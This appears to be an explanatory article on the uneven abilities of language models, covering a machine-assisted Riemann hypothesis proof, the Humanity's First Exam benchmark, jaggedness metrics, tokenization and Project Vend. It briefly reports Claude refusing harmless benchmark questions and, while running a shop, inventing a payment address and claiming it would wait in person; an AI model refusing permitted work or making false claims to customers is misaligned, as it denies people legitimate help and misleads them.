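# Why large language models seem both brilliant and bumbling, and what that means for judging their danger

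## Expert work and elementary mistakes from the same system

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have abilities that are uneven in a way human abilities are not. A model can do work that only a handful of specialists could attempt, then fail at something most people find easy. Researchers call this jaggedness. It matters for public safety because people judge how dangerous these systems are partly by their most striking successes and partly by their most embarrassing mistakes.

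Two cases from November 2026 show how wide the gap between a model's best and worst work can be. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. Riemann tied that irregularity to a function now called the zeta function. His hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the vertical line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

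Alpöge released the proof as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Volunteers went through it within a day. They certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. In a separate check, Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files without an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge supplied early ideas and steered the search, and Claude did much of the later work in parts of number theory that he had not mastered.

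The other case comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which reports how 18 models, including several versions of Claude, did on a Google DeepMind test of questions that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models from different companies get these wrong, although the best ones answer most of the test correctly.

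The two cases differ in difficulty and in whether errors are caught. Alpöge and Claude had to find their proof only once, and Lean would reject any faulty step along the way. A wrong count of mugs reaches the person who asked without any such check.

### Language models, agents and catastrophic risk

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units, with a design loosely inspired by the brain. Adjustable numbers called weights or parameters set how strongly one unit affects another. The model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

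The weights come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he..., where "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. After each guess, a separate training program works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

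Pre-training teaches a model the patterns of language and a great deal of what people have written down, but it does not by itself produce a useful assistant. In the second stage, developers train the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this training uses the choices of people who compare several replies and pick the best. For mathematics and programming, developers can also reward the model when a program or an answer key confirms its answer, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

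Researchers disagree about what a language model has learned by the end of training. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires a working model of the world that the text describes. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. We can judge how dangerous a system is while leaving much of that dispute unsettled, because the judgement depends on what the system can do and how reliably it can do it.

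It also depends on what people connect the system to. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, described an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop for its staff. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. It also passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented an address for payments, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Today's agents are far more capable, but the example still shows that an agent may act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's mistakes have to be acted on by a person.

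Catastrophic risk here means three kinds of very large harm. The first is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a model to help cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon. The second is a large accident, which can happen without ill intent. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it.

Unevenness may affect different risks differently. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense could raise the risk of misuse and accidents. The same gaps might also keep the system dependent on human help, making loss of control less likely. They offer this as an argument and call for empirical research to test it.

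### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

In 1988, long before large language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could excel at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took far more. This became known as Moravec's paradox because it reverses the human sense of difficulty, in which seeing feels effortless and mathematics feels hard.

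The coffee mugs fit Moravec's description well, and so does Toner's example of the models of 2024. The best of them scored around 50% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions written so that a web search would not reveal the answers, but they had trouble telling whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

A model's abilities can also be uneven within reasoning, so the division between perception and reasoning does not explain everything. GPT-3 could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which requires no vision and which pocket calculators had handled for decades.

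A model can also do some parts of a job well and others badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which gave the pattern its current name, reports an experiment on this. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level, and registered the design in advance. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

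The researchers set two kinds of work. One was a series of 18 subtasks about devising a product and bringing it to market, all of which they judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. The other was a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To reach the correct answer, a consultant had to combine spreadsheet figures with material from interviews.

GPT-4 helped the consultants considerably with the product work. Those who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. But it made them less accurate on the business case. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average drop of about 19 percentage points. Most of the consultants could evidently have solved the case unaided.

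The researchers built the case to defeat GPT-4, so the 19-point loss doesn't measure how often a consultant would meet such a task in an ordinary week. The figures also describe a model from early 2023, so they don't show what current systems can do. The idea has lasted, however. In the later journal version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a frontier along which AI improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, even when the tasks belong to the same workflow and seem similarly difficult. Tasks that people find equally hard can fall on either side of the limit of what the AI can do, and nothing about a task shows a worker which side it is on.

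In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularize the idea with the phrase "jagged intelligence". His wording shifted the emphasis from AI's effect on people's work, which the consultant experiment studied, to the system itself.

Taken loosely, though, "jagged" could describe anybody, including an excellent mathematician who cannot cook. Morris and colleagues deal with this by comparing a model with a human population, task by task. They count the model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. On this definition, a system that was equally far below people at every task, or equally far above them, would not be jagged.

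### Two quick inferences

People who hear about the proof and the mugs tend to draw one of two conclusions about danger.

Toner argued that AI that stays bad at some things could still be disruptive and risky in the short run. The warning was meant for some readers of the talk, whom Toner expected to take continued unevenness as a sign that progress would be slow and uneventful. Someone who took that reasoning further might assume that a system that cannot count mugs must be harmless, because it could hardly help to plan an attack or outwit the people who run it.

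The rival conclusion is that a system which does genius-level work must be dangerous. Four days after Alpöge's release, Williams (2026) asked in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* whether the result was a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The result would be such a warning only if skill in number theory were a sign of skill in something else.

The two conclusions contradict each other but rest on the same assumption. Each is an inference from how well a system performs one task to how it would perform a different, more worrying task that nobody has observed it doing. This inference holds only if abilities rise and fall together, so that a system's score on one task indicates its scores on others.

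In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, as Mitchell notes, and employers, schools and examiners rely on this. Anyone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also count a few mugs. Mitchell adds that the rule does not hold for AI, but offers this as a general observation, without a measured comparison between people and models.

The November cases give some reason to take the point seriously. Someone who saw only the mistakes with the mugs and applied the human rule would have wrongly concluded that systems of this kind had no chance of proving a famous theorem. Someone who saw only the proof would have wrongly trusted the same kind of system to count mugs.

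That is a reason to distrust the step in the argument, but a model that miscounts mugs may still be harmless for some other reason, and one that proves theorems may still be dangerous. One pair of cases also doesn't show that a model's abilities are unrelated. Newer models generally do better than older ones on both hard and easy questions, so there is probably some connection. To measure how strong it is, researchers need to test the same models on the same questions more than once, across many tasks.

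## How uneven current models are when measured

The coffee mugs and the neon sign come from Humanity's First Exam, in which Kelly and colleagues gave 544 elementary questions to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking each one six times. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, record how often a model is right on one try or whether it is right at least once in several. A score for the best of several tries measures a model's capability ceiling. Kelly and colleagues also wanted to measure the reliability floor, meaning what a model gets right every time.

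### The questions and the scoring

The team started with mistakes that users had posted on social media after new models came out, and added material from lists of known failures and school-level reasoning exams. They sorted 500 of these prompts (the text, or text and picture, given to a model) into 23 elementary skills, such as counting objects, putting a list in order and following a format instruction. Then they wrote new questions that each needed only one skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense or eyesight, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd.

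The team turned each question into a family of variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture, while keeping the underlying task the same. The neon-sign question is one such variant, and another prompt in its family asks for the colour of every vowel in a phrase. The test has 136 families of four prompts, 79 with pictures and 57 with text only. The models had no search engine and could not run code.

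The scoring starts from two counts for each prompt: n, the number of tries, which is six here, and c, the number of correct answers. Two formulas use them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. If k of the n tries are picked at random, pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all are. When k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, which is ordinary accuracy.

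Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly on five of six tries. There are 15 ways to choose four of those tries. All 15 include a correct answer, so pass@4, the capability ceiling, is 100%. Only five of the 15 avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4, the reliability floor, is 33%.

The main measure in Humanity's First Exam extends pass^4 to a whole family of four prompts. Multiplying their pass^4 values gives the probability that a model answers correctly all 16 times, four times on each prompt.

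### One try against sixteen

With 16 tries spread across a family, even the weakest models found at least one right answer in more than 98% of families. The models differed far more when every answer had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% accuracy on single tries and a score of 92.4% when all 16 had to be right. The table shows six of the 18 models. Its last column is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power, which is the score a model would get if every try had the same independent chance of error.

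| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if every try carried the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | under 1% |

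Small differences in accuracy grow when a model has to be right many times in a row. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen must be right. With only 136 families, the margins of error on the all-16 scores are about 4 to 8 points, so models next to each other in the ranking may be equally good.

Every model in the table also scores much higher than the figure in its last column. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of single tries wrong. If those errors fell at random, it would have about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of answering correctly 16 times in a row. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must cluster on particular prompts. Consistent with this, taking the best of four tries on a prompt raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, and requiring all four to be right lowers it only to 97.5%. It failed roughly a dozen of the 544 prompts almost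 every time and answered nearly all the rest correctly almost every time. Asking again or taking a vote among several answers would not have corrected those dozen failures.

Weaker models are also erratic, getting the same prompt right on one try and wrong on the next. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the all-16 score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it failed on only some tries.

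A model that keeps failing one prompt can usually solve the others in the same family, which suggests that it doesn't lack the underlying skill. If failures on a family's four prompts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's all-16 score would be 0.975 to the fourth power, or about 90%, close to the 92.4% it achieved. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on every try. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same prompt. The models got that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three prompts combined.

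A weakness can therefore be much narrower than "counting" or "spatial reasoning", and models from rival companies can share it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That standard is lenient, because a model can meet it while failing one prompt in the family on every try, as GPT-6.2 Astra did several times. The scores do show that a model's success on one version of a task is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

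Some failures had nothing to do with ability. About 3% were refusals, all by Claude models, whose safety systems blocked harmless questions. If refusals and answers that ran out of space counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Where people and models go wrong

Four people attempted each seed question, using at most pen and paper or a blank scratchpad. They were least accurate on mathematics and symbol handling (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). The models, by contrast, scored highest on mathematics (98%) and lowest on vision (83%).

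Although the questions all look easy, Moravec's reversal of difficulty also appears when they are divided into 19 skills. Across these skills, the Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest skills for people and among the hardest for the models.

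The human and model results can be compared only by the order of the categories, because the human figures cover 315 candidate seeds and the model figures cover the 136 that passed later checks. Most of the human mistakes were slips. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, and three of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

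The team had Claude Fable 5.2 read the models' wrong answers and assign each a cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% figure is partly due to the make-up of the test, since 58% of the prompts include a picture.

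About 40% of the wrong answers were nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the team had changed.

More thinking helps with some of these mistakes and hardly at all with others. Most current models can write intermediate text for themselves before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much, a setting called reasoning effort. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on getting all 16 answers right in mathematics and symbol handling, compared with 55.1% at low effort. On vision it scored 69.9% at high effort and 66.8% at low. Across the 18 models, higher effort added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects. Writing out the steps can help a model catch a slip in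 a calculation, but it doesn't help if the model has misread the picture it is working from.

Effort affects some skills much more than others, so changing it can reverse a model's strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 4 Carbon is about 12 points better at vision than at mathematics on low effort and about 28 points worse on high effort. High effort raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 57.2% to 98.3% in mathematics and from 83.7% to 90.2% in vision, narrowing the gap between the two. A few models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, score about the same overall at either setting. A claim that a model is bad at something may therefore be true at only one setting.

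### How far the choice of questions explains the result

Humanity's First Exam filtered out questions that every model it tried answered reliably, so its error rates don't show how often a user would encounter errors in ordinary use. It kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after question collection ended, so the filter did not target them directly, although it did target earlier models from the same companies.

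The team applied another filter that favoured people, keeping only families whose seed at least three of the four human raters had solved. It then removed families with ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Together, these cuts raised human accuracy on the seeds from 80.3% to 90.8%.

Both filters favour people in the comparison, but the best models still score higher on average. Twelve of the 18 models beat 90.8% on single tries. Leading models fail some questions that almost anyone can answer, but they are not worse than people at elementary questions in general. People's agreement on an answer also doesn't predict which questions models can handle. The models did slightly worse on seeds that all four people had solved (89%) than on seeds that three had solved (93%).

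The human figure has limits too. Each person answered a seed once and never saw the variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4%. A tired or bored person might also miss one question in sixteen.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that were not chosen to make them fail. It ran 23 models 20 times on each of eight tasks that economists have long used to make volunteers work during experiments. The models averaged 100% on adding three numbers and 94.1% on decoding letters with a lookup table, but only 27.2% on counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits and 25.0% on a small Sudoku. These differences are large, and selection against the models cannot account for them. The models were older than the ones Kelly and colleagues tested, and a tight limit on output length, including intermediate reasoning, may have lowered their Sudoku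 scores.

The models in that experiment were not all weak at the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus. A person who chose the best model for each task would have averaged 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. Anyone with access to several systems can use one to make up for some of another's weaknesses.

Trick questions in text are now much less useful for telling people and models apart. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its makers used to state that people outperformed every model they had tested, the best of which had reached 81.9%, but they have since crossed that statement out.

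### A single number for jaggedness

A test like Humanity's First Exam produces dozens of figures for each model. Morris and colleagues propose a way to reduce such figures to a single number, the jaggedness index, which quantifies their task-by-task comparison of models with people.

The calculation begins by expressing the model's score on each task in human terms. Let x be the model's score, μ the average score of a human group and σ the standard deviation of that group, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Then

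z = (x − μ) / σ

gives the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. A z-score of 2 puts it in roughly the top 2 or 3% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. A model may be so far above people on some task that this one figure would swamp all the others, so Morris and colleagues clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks:

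J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the model's average z-score. J is zero when all the z-scores are equal and grows as they spread apart.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tasks. The mathematics task is the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, who averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The visual reasoning task is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher on both tasks.

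| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the distance is 3.01 and the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the distance is 1.81 and the index is 0.91. By this measure the newer model is more even, because it gained more in visual reasoning than in mathematics.

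Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few for anything more. Any published value of the index depends on which tasks were included. If there were a third task on which both models scored two standard deviations below people, the index would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, a rise instead of a fall.

The index also depends on which people serve as the baseline. In the example, the mathematics baseline comes from students who qualified for a selective competition, while the visual baseline comes from people closer to the general population. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.01 and 1.26.

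Clipping causes a more serious problem for judging danger. Once a model is three standard deviations above people at some skill, further progress at that skill doesn't change the index, so a system that became ten times better at finding flaws in software could have the same jaggedness as before. A z-score can't be calculated for a feat that no person has managed, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no spread of human scores. A model may also reach a benchmark's maximum score before clipping starts. The AIME has a maximum of 15 points, so no model can have a z-score above 2.50 on it.

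The index can also fall while a model becomes more capable. In the Gemini example, both z-scores went up and the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38, but the index dropped by 0.60. Lower jaggedness therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weaker system, although a model could reach the same lower figure by losing some of its skill in mathematics.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that compressing a profile into one number loses detail, and they want people to look at both the whole profile and the general level of ability. The profile is more useful for judging a particular harm because it shows how strong or weak a model is in each area.

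### Why benchmark scores rise together

The evidence so far suggests that skill at one task is a poor predictor of skill at another. But in other studies that compare many models on many benchmarks, the models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest.

The research group Epoch AI measured this with the same rank correlation that Kelly and colleagues used. Across pairs of benchmarks, the median correlation between models' scores was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that write better code therefore also tend to reason better.

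Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together. They usually measure it with principal component analysis. The researcher subtracts each test's average from its scores, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers. If all the weights are positive and the sum accounts for a large share of the variation, researchers can reasonably call it a general factor. In people, this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

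The figures for language models are as high as those for people, or higher. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component captures about half the variation in a large collection of benchmarks, and that every benchmark has a positive weight on it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gets 90% from 19 models and five benchmarks. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that abilities correlate at least as strongly in AI as in people.

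They probably overstate the link, because the models come from different years. If children aged five to fifteen took a reading test and an arithmetic test, their scores would correlate strongly, since older children do better at both. The correlation would be weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Similarly, early language models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, as Krakauer points out. Developers also train on overlapping text and work to improve their models' scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

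Krakauer split the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release systems that reason at length before answering. The later group has only four models, too few to establish a decline, though a decline is what one would expect if developers had begun to specialise.

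The choice of benchmarks also matters. Some studies have found three factors where others found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to test sets that leave out too many relevant abilities. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted 15,934 research papers on language models by the abilities they studied. Word meaning and reasoning each featured in more than a fifth of the papers, while six of the 14 areas of ability appeared in fewer than 2%. If benchmarks concentrate on the same few areas, their scores will agree more than scores from a broader set would.

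Epoch AI has built its Capabilities Index on the general factor. The index places models and benchmarks on one scale, an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and currently Epoch AI feeds 41 benchmarks into it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The formula predicts a score of 50% when C equals D, and 88% when α(C − D) is 2. A computer program finds the values that best fit models' actual scores, and one value of C per model reproduces those scores well.

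### How a strong general factor and large gaps can both be real

The general factor describes how models differ from one another, so a weakness that every model shares may not affect it, even if that weakness is enormous by human standards. Such a weakness still counts as jaggedness, which describes how models differ from people.

The results of Humanity's First Exam show both patterns. The 18 models rank in nearly the same order by their all-16 scores in mathematics and symbol handling as by their scores in vision, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Yet all 18 models scored lower in vision than in mathematics, while people did better in vision.

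These findings are compatible because principal component analysis subtracts the average score on each benchmark before looking for a common factor. If every model scores 30 points lower in vision than in mathematics, the subtraction removes that gap and leaves only the differences among models. Epoch AI's index does something similar through D, the difficulty of a benchmark, which is estimated from the scores of AI systems. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes that the index therefore reflects how hard a task is for AI rather than for people. Counting mugs can rank as harder on that scale than solving a competition problem.

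Averaging also hides gaps. A benchmark score summarises hundreds of questions, so one variant that 15 of 18 models get wrong barely changes it. But that failure would matter most to someone who relies on a model for that exact task.

Even among models, the general factor does not explain all the differences in scores. The next component in Epoch AI's analysis separates models that are good at agent tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. The title calls this component "Claudiness" because Claude models fit the first pattern. The component is barely distinguishable from chance, but later figures from Epoch AI support part of it. Claude models have done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general score would predict, although by the spring of 2026 the gap in mathematics was less than a point for the newest versions.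 A system trained for one purpose could be more uneven still. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

A model that proves a famous theorem very likely ranks high among models on most other benchmarks, including those for skills that could do harm. That is a good reason to expect more from it than from a model that fails at school algebra. But a high ranking doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough to carry out a particular dangerous task. When counting objects in pictures, for example, the best model may still make errors that a child would not.

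How far the expectation extends beyond existing benchmarks depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

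The difference matters most for abilities that no developer has tried to improve. In the deep world, progress in mathematics would improve those abilities too, whether or not anyone wanted it to, while in the contingent world it might not. Epoch AI considers Claude's distinctive profile slight evidence for the contingent view, since a company that concentrated on coding agents did not also get outstanding mathematics. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat better evidence. A direct test would check whether scores on a skill that is unusual for models follow the general factor. Choosing that skill is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

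## What models cannot see or keep track of

A model can reason soundly and still get an easy question wrong because the information it needed never reached it or was no longer available when it answered. A student who misreads a sum from the back of a classroom makes the same kind of mistake. Language models can lose information when software splits text into tokens or converts a picture into numbers, or when a long task produces more text than they can take in at once.

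### Why "strawberry" was hard

In 2024, leading chatbots often said that the word "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. The mistake starts with the tokenizer, the program that prepares text for a model.

Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model. In a common method called byte-pair encoding, a program starts with single characters and searches a large body of text for the most common adjacent pair. It adds that pair, perhaps "th", to the vocabulary and searches again, now treating "th" as a single unit. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 entries or more. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several.

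Suppose a tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". It replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary, say 496, 675 and 15717. For each number, the model looks up a vector, a long list of values that it learned in training. The number 15717 doesn't show that "berry" has five letters or that two of them are r's.

The model can still learn the spelling of a token like "berry" from the dictionaries and spelling lessons in its training text, much as it learns the capital of France. But if it answers immediately, it has to recall the letters of all three tokens and count the r's within the computation that produces its next token.

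A model can count the r's in "strawberry" much more easily if it spells the word out first. When it writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y with a space between the letters, each letter becomes a separate token. The r's are in the third, eighth and ninth places, and the model can count them one at a time. This probably helps explain why higher reasoning effort raised some models' scores so much on mathematics and symbol handling in Humanity's First Exam.

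Using a line of code to count the letters is even more reliable. The model writes the tokens for "strawberry" into a command that counts r's, and the software turns those tokens back into letters before running the command, so the model doesn't need to know the spelling.

### How a picture becomes a list of vectors

Models that accept pictures also divide them into pieces. Belotti and colleagues describe tokens as parts of words or patches of an image, and note that their size varies by company.

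In a typical design, software resizes the picture, for example to 448 by 448 pixels, and cuts it into square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. That gives 28 rows of 28 patches, or 784. A neural network called an image encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds information about its position. Its later layers combine information from different patches. Some systems then merge neighbouring vectors to save computation, and merging them in blocks of four would leave 196. The language model receives these vectors alongside the tokens of the user's question.

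An image can lose detail at several points. Shrinking a large photograph may erase a thin line or a wisp of steam. The encoder may also discard details that its training did not require it to keep. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with captions, and a caption such as "a clock on a kitchen wall" fits equally well whether the clock shows ten past ten or twenty past ten.

Reading a clock can depend on details smaller than a patch. The minute hand turns six degrees a minute, which moves the tip of an 80-pixel hand about eight pixels, or half the width of a patch. A model that confuses the two hands will read three o'clock as a quarter past twelve. It could detect the error, because at a quarter past twelve the hour hand should be 7.5 degrees past the twelve, but that moves the tip of a 50-pixel hour hand less than seven pixels.

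Crossing lines and overlapping objects cause a different problem, because the answer depends on how patches fit together. Each patch may hold a clear piece of a line, but the model must work out which piece on the far side of a crossing continues it. Where two mugs overlap, one patch can contain parts of both, and the model must match each part to its mug before it can count them. To follow an arrow, it must find which end has the head and then follow that direction across the picture to the target.

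Toner's example of the crossing lines dates from 2024. The experiment by Belotti and colleagues is more recent, from May 2026. They presented all eight tasks to the 23 models as images with written instructions, and accepted only exact answers.

The models read clear digits very well. In 97.6% of runs, they found the only two numbers in a grid of 16 decimals that added up to 10, out of 120 possible pairs. They also did fairly well on distorted text, copying all 12 letters and digits correctly in 77.4% of runs.

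Models did much worse when they had to copy nine characters drawn from slashes, brackets, underscores and spaces, averaging 37.0%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 75%. Belotti and colleagues explain that models tend to alter or reformat such strings with no indication of the change. A reader can often guess a blurred letter from the rest of a word, but nothing in these strings indicates whether a slash or a space comes next.

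The models also usually failed to count the zeros in a grid of 150 digits, though the reason is less clear. They could read digits in the other pictures, so poor vision is probably not the whole explanation. Belotti and colleagues point to the models' design, which is known to make counting and listing many items difficult. A tester could separate the two causes by giving the models the same grid as text.

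Telling the models that they would earn money for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. Newer versions did do better, with Gemini Pro's average over the eight tasks rising by 22 percentage points between versions 2.5 and 3.1. Even the newer models in Humanity's First Exam still struggle with pictures. Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning effort did little to reduce these errors.

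### Running a shop with a limited memory

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from yesterday's mistakes as an employee would. Information about the current job has to be in its context window, which limits how much text and other input it can process at once. When a job outgrows the window, software has to drop or summarise older material, or store it in notes that the model can look up.

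Some jobs fit in a model's context window far more easily than others. Toner contrasts a software project, which is already text that someone can paste in, with the work of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception. A model could be good at each step and still lack most of what the colleague knows.

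Project Vend, the experiment in which Claude ran a shop for Anthropic's staff, tested this kind of work over weeks. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. They gave it a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would have been too long for its context window.

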